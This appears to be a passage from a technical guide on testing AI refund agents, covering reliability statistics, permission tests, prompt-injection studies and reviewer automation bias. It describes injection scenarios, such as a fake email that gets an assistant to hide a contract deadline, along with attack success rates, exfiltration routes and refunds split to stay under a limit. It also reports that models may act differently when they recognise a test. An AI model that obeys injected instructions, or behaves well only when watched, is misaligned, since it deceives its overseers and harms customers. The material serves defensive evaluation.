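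Two agents with the same average can therefore pose different problems for the retailer. One might handle nine kinds of refund perfectly and always fail at the tenth, which gives a pass^8 of 90%. Another might succeed 90% of the time at every kind, which gives 43%. If the ten kinds were equally common, both would make the same number of errors. But the retailer could remove nearly all of the first agent's errors by sending the tenth kind to a clerk. The second agent's errors could occur in any request, and it might give different answers to two customers with the same complaint.

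Readers of a supplier's brochure could confuse pass^k with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the refund that went right in 8 runs out of 10, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those runs include a success. Pass@k makes sense for computer code, where a programmer can generate several attempts and keep one that passes the tests, but not for refunds, which a retailer has to get right the first time.

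Red Hat's guide *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) uses "pass@k" in yet another sense. It recommends running each query eight times against the live model and requiring the agent to choose the right tool in, for example, 85% of the runs, which means at least seven of the eight. An agent that chose correctly 70% of the time would still pass about one test in four. Red Hat intends the method as a nightly check for changes in behaviour, and it suits that purpose, but eight runs are too few to justify a release.

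### How many trials are enough

The rarer the failure the retailer needs to rule out, the more trials it needs. If an agent fails at a true rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If no run fails, testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*.

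After 300 clean trials, the upper limit on the rate of bad refunds is 1%, which would still allow 100 in a month of 10,000. After 3,000 clean trials, it is 0.1%, or 10 bad refunds. The true number could be lower, even zero, but the trials don't prove it.

The limit rises with each failure. The table lists how many runs the retailer would need to show that Version B's error rate is below 0.4%, the highest rate that keeps its expected loss within $4,000 a month.

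| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Runs needed to show less than 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 750 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 1,190 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 1,570 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | about 2,630 |

The acceptance threshold suggested earlier, at most five wrong amounts in 1,000 runs, is too lenient for this purpose. An agent that just met it could have a true error rate of about 1%, or 105 wrong refunds a month. A requirement of no errors in 750 runs would be strict enough, but it would also reject most good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2%, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors would give such an agent a better chance of passing.

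This arithmetic assumes that the test cases resemble live ones. If 2% of real requests involve gift cards and none of the test cases do, Version B could pass 3,000 trials without an error and then get all 200 gift-card refunds wrong every month. Repeating a task is the right way to measure consistency, but estimating the overall error rate takes many different cases. Running 30 tasks 100 times each produces 3,000 runs, yet testers learn little from them about requests unlike those 30.

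Testers can use a different mix of cases from the one in live use if they know how common each kind of case is there. Suppose one request in 100 has a slow confirmation, and double refunds happen only in those requests. If Version B makes no double refunds in 500 runs with slow confirmations, the upper limit is 0.6% of those requests, or 0.6 double refunds a month. Establishing the same limit with randomly chosen requests would take about 50,000 runs, because only about one run in 100 would have a slow confirmation.

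Running the trials may cost little. A retail run on τ-bench cost about 61 cents in 2024, including the simulated customer, so 3,000 runs would have cost roughly $1,800. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) ran 1,280 simpler trials for less than $10, and notes that estimating rare failures precisely may take 10,000 or more. Most of the work is writing thousands of different cases and establishing the right answer to each.

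### Reworded requests and broken tools

A trial in which every tool works and every customer writes clearly is easier than the agent's real job. Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents depend on such conditions. They tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks involving web browsing and file handling. They ran each task five times without changes. They also reworded the requests, adding typing errors and sentence fragments, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%.

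The overall reliability score improved only slightly across two years of new models, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Sierra reports a similar pattern in the third version of its benchmark, where some models with lower scores were much more consistent over repeated trials. On the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

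Most models coped well with failed calls and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The result for failed calls may be too favourable, because the test harness in the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error. At the stated probabilities, these retries would clear nearly nine in ten faults. If the experiments followed this code, the agent had to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls.

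Gupta's experiment returned errors such as timeouts straight to the agent. He gave two older models, in two agent designs, 20 short tasks in areas such as travel booking and online shopping. Rewording the tasks lowered the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. The simpler design recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults. The more complex one, which reflects on its mistakes before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52.

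With so few faults, the difference between the designs could easily be chance. The same is true of Gupta's finding that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too quickly, do the most damage. Agents failed in 5 of 80 runs with rate limits and in 3 of 80 with a mixture of faults. The experiment is also too small to support Gupta's general advice to expect 70–80% success in live use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

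For Version B, the most dangerous fault is a payment that succeeds without a confirmation, and neither experiment includes it. In the published pseudocode, a call that times out never runs, so retrying is always safe. An agent that always retried after a timeout would do well in either experiment, but at the refund desk it would pay a customer twice whenever the first payment had gone through without a confirmation.

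The retailer's own test for double refunds covers this fault. Testers should run it first with the payment system's duplicate protection switched off, to see what the assistant does, and then with the protection switched on, to see whether it works.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without review. They point out that an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own if it succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. The retailer could therefore require consistent results from Version B for every common kind of refund, and allow Version A more variation if clerks catch enough of its errors.

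### Errors in the tests

Errors in a trial's tasks or answer key can distort its results. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Agents were significantly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Their calibration was also better, because the full set had penalised them for being confident in correct answers that were marked wrong.

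Graders can also pass agents that should fail. In a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found graders that gave credit for doing nothing. This can happen with an end-state check. If a customer asks for a refund after the deadline and the policy requires a refusal, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that crashes before reading the message passes. The retailer can find such cases by running a dummy agent that does nothing. Any task that the dummy passes needs a further check, such as whether the assistant told the customer why it could not give a refund.

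Simulated customers also make mistakes. In τ-bench, one accepted the lamp the agent recommended, but didn't check whether it was the one she had asked for. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers make such mistakes too, and that agents should cope with them. That is a fair expectation of agents, but the retailer still has to find out whether its own customers behave like the simulated ones, which it can do by comparing the simulated conversations with real messages from its archive.

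Where no database records the answer, testers often use another language model as the grader. Rabanser and colleagues did this to detect rule violations, and they list the grader's reliability among the limits of their work. Small grading errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose Version B breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the grader catches 80% of violations but also flags 2% of the runs with no violation. It will report about 28 violations, of which only 8 are real. This grader could not show whether the assistant had met an acceptance threshold of 0.4%.

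The retailer should therefore check payments against the ledger and use model graders only for matters such as whether an explanation is clear. Before relying on a model grader, testers should have people grade a sample of the same runs, including some with known violations, and compare their grades with the model's.

### Gaps in coverage

Programmers can measure what share of a program's code their tests have run. This measure is of little use for an agent, whose behaviour depends mostly on the model. There is no accepted standard for agents, but Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of tool-use patterns, trajectories, memory and side effects. Rabanser and colleagues propose grouping similar behaviours and counting how many groups the tests include.

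The retailer could do a simple version of this with its logs. It would list every sequence of tool calls that occurred in the sandbox, such as looking up the order, checking the policy, paying and sending an email, and then look for new sequences during a trial on live work. If one request in 20 produces a new sequence, the sandbox is missing much of what the assistant does. If new sequences are rare, the sandbox covers more of it, though a sequence already on the list can still contain a wrong amount.

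### Models that recognise a test

Even a sandbox with the right cases can give misleading results if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. In an open statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models now understand their circumstances so well that evaluators are losing the ability to see how the models act when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. He also said there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

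These are expert opinions about safety tests of leading models, and they don't show how much the problem would affect a refund assistant. But a retailer's sandbox may be easy to recognise as a test. Every customer might be called "Test User", every order might have the same date, and the payment tool might have "mock" in its name.

The retailer can measure part of the effect by running the same 500 cases twice, once with these signs left in and once with realistic names, dates and tools. If the assistant skips the identity check in 1% of the obvious tests and 4% of the realistic ones, the 1% figure is not a reliable guide to how it will behave with customers. If the rates are the same, the retailer has learned less, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing the sandbox results with the assistant's outputs on live cases, which are recorded but not acted on, would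 give a better indication.

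## Tests of permissions and resistance to attack

The simulated customers in a sandbox can be vague or mistaken, but they don't try to cheat. A real refund desk also deals with people who want money they aren't owed, so testers prepare for them with two kinds of test. In a permission test, testers attempt something the agent should never be able to do, such as paying $500 without approval, and check that software outside the model blocks it. The test either passes or fails. In an attack test, they try to mislead the model and measure how often they succeed. That rate depends on the attackers' skill and the number of attempts they get.

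The same score can mean different things in the two tests. A payment system that blocks the $500 refund 99 times in 100 has failed, because a limit in software should hold every time, but a model that resists 99 of 100 attempts to mislead it may be among the best available.

### How outsiders misuse an agent

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that this can work because current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and outside data, such as emails and web pages, into a single input. The model has to work out which parts to follow, and a well-written email can mislead it. Older software has the same weakness wherever it fails to separate commands from data. At the refund desk, the hidden instructions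 could be in the customer's message, a photographed receipt or a courier's tracking page.

The "confused deputy" is a related problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater rights for them. A customer who can't issue a refund only has to persuade Version B, which can. A plausible lie may be enough, without any hidden instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

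One remedy is for the payment system to check the rights of both the agent and the person making the request. If it pays refunds only to the card that bought the goods, a stranger who deceives Version B about someone else's order gains nothing.

### Testing what the software refuses

Testers can run most permission tests without the model. They use the assistant's login to send forbidden commands directly to the payment system. If the system accepts one, the model's behaviour is the only protection against an attacker using the assistant to steal money. The table lists some tests for Version B.

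| What testers try | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Pay $201 without approval | The system refuses |
| Refund a card that did not pay for the order | The system refuses |
| Get approval for $300, then change the amount to $900 | The system refuses |
| Use one approval for two refunds | The system refuses the second |
| Raise the $200 limit from the assistant's own account | The system refuses |
| Use a login that expired yesterday | The system refuses |
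| Withdraw the right to pay halfway through a run | The next payment fails |
| Switch off the software that checks payments | All payments stop |

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one way to enforce such limits. Before each tool call, a separate program compares the tool, the amount and the recipient with a written policy, then allows or refuses the call. The program doesn't use a model to decide, so the same call always gets the same result. An attacker may trick the agent's model into requesting a payment, but the program still refuses any payment the policy forbids. The check typically takes about 53 milliseconds, which a customer wouldn't notice.

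Uchibeke founded the company that develops and runs this product, but he acknowledges its gaps. The check works only if the agent's harness sends every call through it, so testers also have to look for tools that bypass it. The design includes a third answer, which passes a call to a person for approval, but the company has not built it yet. The product's users have to build their own approval step, which the retailer would have to test separately.

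The tests involving logins address weaknesses that the Directorate and its partners describe. An agent's credentials are easier to steal when they never change or when several agents share them. Sharing also makes it hard to tell from the logs which agent made a payment. A system is also vulnerable if it checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the saved result. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps acting on its saved permissions, and the attacker eventually reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

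Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the IT consultancy Caylent, recommends in TechTarget's *AI agent security* giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and monitoring failed actions as well as successful ones. If Version B tries to pay $500 and the system blocks the payment, the permission test has passed, but testers should still find out why the assistant tried to make it.

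### Read-only tools that send data out

Version A has no tool for changing records, but it may still be able to leak them. Opening a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can carry information. An agent that can read customer records and open any web address can therefore send those records out. Advice that includes an image from another site creates a similar risk, because the clerk's browser contacts that site to display the image.

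An end-state check finds none of this because the retailer's database stays the same. A check on tool calls may also miss it. Uchibeke notes that his product doesn't cover the display of a model's output, which involves no tool call.

To check for leaks, testers can add an invented customer with a distinctive name and address to the sandbox, record all outgoing traffic and search it for those details. The search could miss data that the model has reworded or encoded. Allowing the tool and the clerk's screen to contact only approved sites is a firmer protection, and testers can confirm this restriction with a permission test.

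The retailer can also limit the data that could leak. The Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Version A likewise needs only the order in question, not the whole customer database. Testers can use its login to request another customer's order and check that the system refuses.

### What attack studies have found

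CAISI's January 2025 evaluation shows how much the result depends on the attacks, although the model it tested, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent doing a legitimate task comes across instructions to do something harmful. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in the simulated office, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the three other simulated settings, which had played no part in their development.

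A retailer that replays a published list of attacks could make the same mistake as someone who relied on the 11% figure. Model developers can train against published attacks, so a good score may show only that the model resists those attacks.

CAISI also found that an average success rate can obscure the most important result. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five harmful tasks, but the rate varied widely by task. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy and very damaging. Stealing a large amount of data worked less often but could do far more harm than sending a harmless email. At the refund desk, testers should report the rate for false refunds separately from the rate for revealing the returns policy, which is already public.

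Public competitions have since produced much larger samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that testers should give attachments and web pages at least as much attention as the customer's own words.

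Across all attempts, the success rate in the competition was about 3.4%, but the average over user sessions was 12.7%, and a supplier could quote either figure.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition that covered only attacks hidden in outside data. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all cases, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The user then receives a normal-looking summary that omits the deadline.

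Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than those for hidden attacks in 2025, but they don't show how much security improved, because the models were newer, the attackers also had to conceal what they had done, and the rates were calculated per attempt.

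Both competitions ran on a platform owned by Gray Swan AI, which also makes an automated attack tool that developers use in evaluations. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those attacked, co-wrote the 2026 paper. The participants did not know which model they were attacking, which limits one source of bias.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A dishonest customer would have to guess much of this. But participants had only one turn, while a customer can send more messages.

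Buyers also cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of hidden instructions, attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 but only 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the models in the 2026 competition differed sharply in security, and such comparisons can help buyers choose between them.

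### Counting attempts

A low success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, or 63%

If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the 2026 competition, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 39%. A refund desk with 10,000 requests a month might not notice 100 attempts, since they make up only 1% of its messages.

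In practice, repeated attacks are rarely independent. When CAISI repeated its attacks on the five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual rate was lower because the same attack kept failing on some tasks.

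The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn. In the 2026 competition, successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A customer who finds a message that gets a false refund can therefore expect it to work again, and may post it online. Switching to another model might not help, because the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

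Attackers can now automate the search for ways to mislead a model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents that shared notes as they searched. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with up to 150 attempts per scenario. When Argon also ran the attack, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% with up to 320 attempts.

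All three figures describe the same model, so a claim that an agent "resists 100% of attacks" means little without knowing the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested their own company's models with the external defences switched off. The attackers' goal was an unrelated and often harmless tool call, so the rates don't show how often Argon would help steal money. The researchers chose such goals to separate a model's ability to ignore outside instructions from its ability to recognise obvious harm.

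An acceptance threshold for an attack test should therefore specify the attacker as well as the permitted number of failures. The retailer might require no false refunds in 100 scenarios when a model at least as capable as the assistant's own makes up to 150 attempts at each. The retailer should also repeat the test regularly, because its result becomes less reliable as attackers improve, even if the agent stays the same. The result of a permission test remains valid until somebody changes the software or its settings.

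These tests don't predict how many attacks will succeed each month. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested models with *CART*, a method from Microsoft Research that uses the results of each test to choose the next. It found more failures than replaying a fixed set of tests, for every model where they could compare the two. They warn that the resulting rates don't describe real use, because the method deliberately concentrates on weak points. To estimate a monthly loss, the retailer also needs to know how many customers will attack the assistant and how hard they will try, which it can only guess before launch.

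### Slanted advice

Even without a payment tool, an attacker can profit from Version A by making it recommend a refund, if the clerk usually follows its advice. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that agents may be easier to mislead in what they say than in what they do. The researchers tested seven web-browsing agents with hidden instructions, most of which came from real websites. The unchanged instructions succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When other models revised each failed attack, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%.

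For every agent, attacks that aimed only to change its answer succeeded more often than attacks that aimed to change something in its environment.

| Model in the agent | Attacks on the answer | Attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 91% |

With Claude Sonnet 5, the attacks on the answer succeeded about five times as often. A company that tests a recommender only for forbidden actions would miss the attacks most likely to work against it. However, the rates measure how often answers were altered, not how often harm followed, and a clerk might notice bad advice.

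*BrowseSafe++* also includes a clean copy of every page, and the retailer can use the same design. Testers give Version A the same request with and without hidden instructions and compare the recommendations. They should run each test several times, because the advice may vary between identical runs. If the assistant recommends a refund in 5% of the clean runs and 40% of the runs with hidden instructions, the hidden text has changed its advice.

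Some companies use a detector to screen what the agent reads, and these detectors need to be tested on harmless material too. Chen and colleagues asked general models to spot hidden instructions in web pages. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of these models, but it wrongly flagged about 14–15% of clean pages. At that rate, the retailer would send around 1,400 to 1,500 honest requests a month to a clerk, although customer messages may be easier to judge than web pages. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged between 1% and 7% of clean pages. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which has its own browser agent and so a commercial interest in such defences.

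Asking a model whether a page contains an attack cannot replace testing how it behaves during a task. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed hidden instructions during a task, the same model had flagged those instructions as an attack in a separate detection test.

### Harmful actions and chains of allowed steps

For Version B, testers also need scenarios in which the customer is the attacker. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) adapts the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench for this purpose. It marks the tool calls that would break the company's policy, such as changing an order without verifying the customer's identity, and scores whether an attacker can get the agent to make them rather than whether the agent completes the task. An assistant that becomes confused and pays nobody would therefore do badly in the original test and well in this one.

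The hardest attacks to detect are made up of steps that are each allowed. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine maintenance, but together they amount to a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up files and demand payment. Similarly, a customer at the refund desk might claim $190 on each of ten orders, keeping every refund below the $200 limit while collecting $1,900 in total.

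A program that checks each call separately can't detect this. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness in his product and plans to add checks on running totals. The retailer could set a monthly limit for each customer as well as the daily ceiling for the whole desk. Testers would then attempt the ten refunds and confirm that the payments stop at the limit. They should repeat the test with the refunds spread over several conversations, because an assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the earlier ones.

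### Whether enforced limits make attack tests unnecessary

If software reliably blocks every dangerous action, it may not matter how easily the model is misled. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told TechTarget that "instruction is not containment", meaning that technical controls, rather than the model, should enforce an agent's boundaries. On this view, the retailer should spend its money on limits it can verify with a yes-or-no test, instead of measuring how often attacks mislead the model, a rate that depends on the attacker and will soon be out of date.

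Uchibeke offers the most direct evidence for this position. His company ran a public game in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. On the hardest level, where the policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, all 879 attempts failed. This shows that the software enforced its policy under pressure, but a bank could achieve the same security by not giving the agent a payment tool, and a useful agent has to be able to make payments.

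The easiest level is more informative about useful agents. The model itself declined to make a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts. The policy check allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it, because they fell within the agent's permissions. Limiting the amount an agent can pay does not prevent it from paying the wrong person.

Version B has the same problem. Software can check that an order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price and that the money goes back to the original card, but not whether a customer who reports a broken lamp is lying. For small refunds, the retailer has left that judgement to the model.

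Enforced limits therefore help to estimate the largest possible loss, while attack tests help to estimate the probable loss. The retailer can lose at most $30,000 in a day because of the daily ceiling. To estimate what it will probably lose, suppose that dishonest customers send 500 messages a month, 5% of them succeed, and the average false refund is $120. The expected loss is 500 × 0.05 × $120, or $3,000 a month. Attack tests can improve the estimate of the success rate, but not of the number of messages. If better attackers raised the success rate to 40%, the expected loss would be $24,000 a month, and the daily ceiling would never come into effect.

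The retailer should still begin with the limits and permission tests, especially for payments it can't recover, because both Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues conclude from their attack studies that companies should not rely on the model's own resistance. It should then use attack tests to decide how much authority to allow within those limits.

Permission limits help less with a system that only recommends. They can stop Version A from reading other customers' orders or contacting unknown websites, but they can't block slanted advice, because giving advice is what Version A is allowed to do. Only the model's resistance to attack and the clerk's judgement protect against slanted advice, so attack tests matter at least as much for Version A as for Version B.

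## Experiments with the people who review or approve

Clerks decide whether to follow Version A's advice, and they approve or reject Version B's larger refunds. Both arrangements rely on clerks noticing when the assistant is wrong, so the retailer has to test the clerks as well as the software.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A clerk may pay the wrong amount because the assistant recommended it, or overlook an expired deadline because the assistant didn't mention it.

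### Testing the person and the advice together

Access to a capable model doesn't always improve people's decisions. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), doctors who could consult a language model did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model working alone scored higher than either group. A hospital that tested only the model could therefore overestimate how much it would help its doctors.

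Bad advice can make capable people perform worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the answers. The doctors given only sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20.

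These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it was right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, so some doctors may never have seen the errors. The effect on those who did was probably larger.

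The trial had no group that worked without advice, so its results can't separate doctors whom the errors misled from doctors who lacked useful help. A doctor who would have missed a difficult diagnosis anyway also lowers the second group's score. The retailer needs a group of refund clerks who work without the assistant so that it can tell these two effects apart.

### The final error rate

When each decision is either right or wrong, the error rate after review is

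final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. A clerk who rejects a wrong amount but then pays a different wrong amount has not caught the error in this sense.

Suppose the assistant is wrong in 5% of cases, and clerks catch 60% of its errors but overturn 1% of its correct advice. The final error rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 2.95%. Of 10,000 decisions a month, 200 are wrong because clerks missed the assistant's errors and 95 because they overturned correct advice.

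The retailer now installs a better model that is wrong in only 2% of cases. The result depends on how the clerks respond.

| | Advice that is wrong (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct advice overturned (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| Better assistant, clerks just as careful | 2% | 60% | 1% | 1.78% |
| Better assistant, clerks less careful | 2% | 20% | 1% | 2.58% |
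| Better assistant, clerks accept everything | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2.00% |

If the assistant makes 60% fewer errors, but the clerks see fewer and stop looking for them, the final error rate falls by only about an eighth. These less careful clerks also do worse than clerks who accept everything, because they overturn correct advice more often than they catch errors.

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the assistant's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If *f* is 1%, a reviewer has to correct more than 19% of the errors when the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 49% when it is wrong 2% of the time. If the assistant is wrong less than about 1% of the time, even a reviewer who corrects every error will add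 more errors than they remove.

This affects the earlier estimate of Version A's losses, which assumed that clerks never overturn correct advice. If 1% of its advice is wrong, clerks who catch 60% of the errors prevent 60 wrong decisions a month. They also cause 99 new ones if they overturn 1% of the correct advice, but only about 10 if they overturn 0.1%, in which case the review is worthwhile. The retailer therefore has to measure *f* as carefully as *d*.

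The formula counts every error equally. A clerk who wrongly changes ten $20 refunds but stops one wrong payment of $5,000 has saved the retailer money, so testers should weight each kind of error by its cost.

### How automation affects the people who supervise it

Research from before language models supports the worry about vigilance. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action.

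Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings instead. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
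| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| How heavy people felt their workload was | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked but left them less able to cope when it failed. The third row is the closest to automation bias, because it includes errors such as following wrong advice without noticing. In that row, five experiments found that awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

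The drawbacks were greatest when the system went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, which only some of the six measured. Version A already chooses an action in this sense, because it recommends a decision. The retailer could test a more limited assistant that finds the order and the relevant policy clause but leaves the decision to the clerk.

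*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with a similar result. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster than those with more.

None of this gives the retailer a value for *d*. Rankings don't show how large an effect is, most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and a breakdown of automation is more like an outage at the refund desk than a wrong recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt predictions about complex systems that are based on experiments, which is a reason for the retailer to test its own clerks on its own cases.

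### An experiment at the refund desk

The retailer could randomly assign 60 clerks to three equal groups. The first works without the assistant, the second sees the order and the policy clause the assistant found, and the third sees both of these and its recommendation. Each clerk handles the same 200 past requests, for which experienced staff have already agreed on the right answer. In ten of these requests, testers plant a mistake in the assistant's output, such as an outdated clause and the wrong refund that follows from it.

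Clerks should work at their normal pace, with the usual queue and interruptions. A clerk with a quiet room and an hour for ten cases will catch errors that the same clerk would miss on a busy day.

Testers record how many planted errors the clerks catch, how much correct advice they overturn and how long each decision takes. They also compare the final error rates of all three groups. If clerks with recommendations make more errors than clerks without the assistant, the assistant is doing harm, and the retailer would have to decide whether any time saved is worth the extra errors. For decisions with no agreed answer, testers can follow *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of the trial in Pakistan, which calls for reviewers who don't know which group they are scoring and a scoring guide designed to detect uncritical acceptance.

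The 20 clerks who see recommendations would face 200 planted errors between them. If they caught 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 67%. The real interval would be wider, because some clerks are more careful than others, so one clerk's ten decisions tend to be similar. Adding clerks would therefore narrow it more than giving each clerk more cases. A retailer with only eight clerks could have each work some days with the assistant and others without it, in random order.

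#### How many errors to plant, and which

People probably look harder for errors when they expect to find them. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, far more than a company would accept from a working system. Doctors who noticed one bad recommendation may have become suspicious of the rest. If so, the trial underestimated how often they would follow a bad recommendation when errors are rare.

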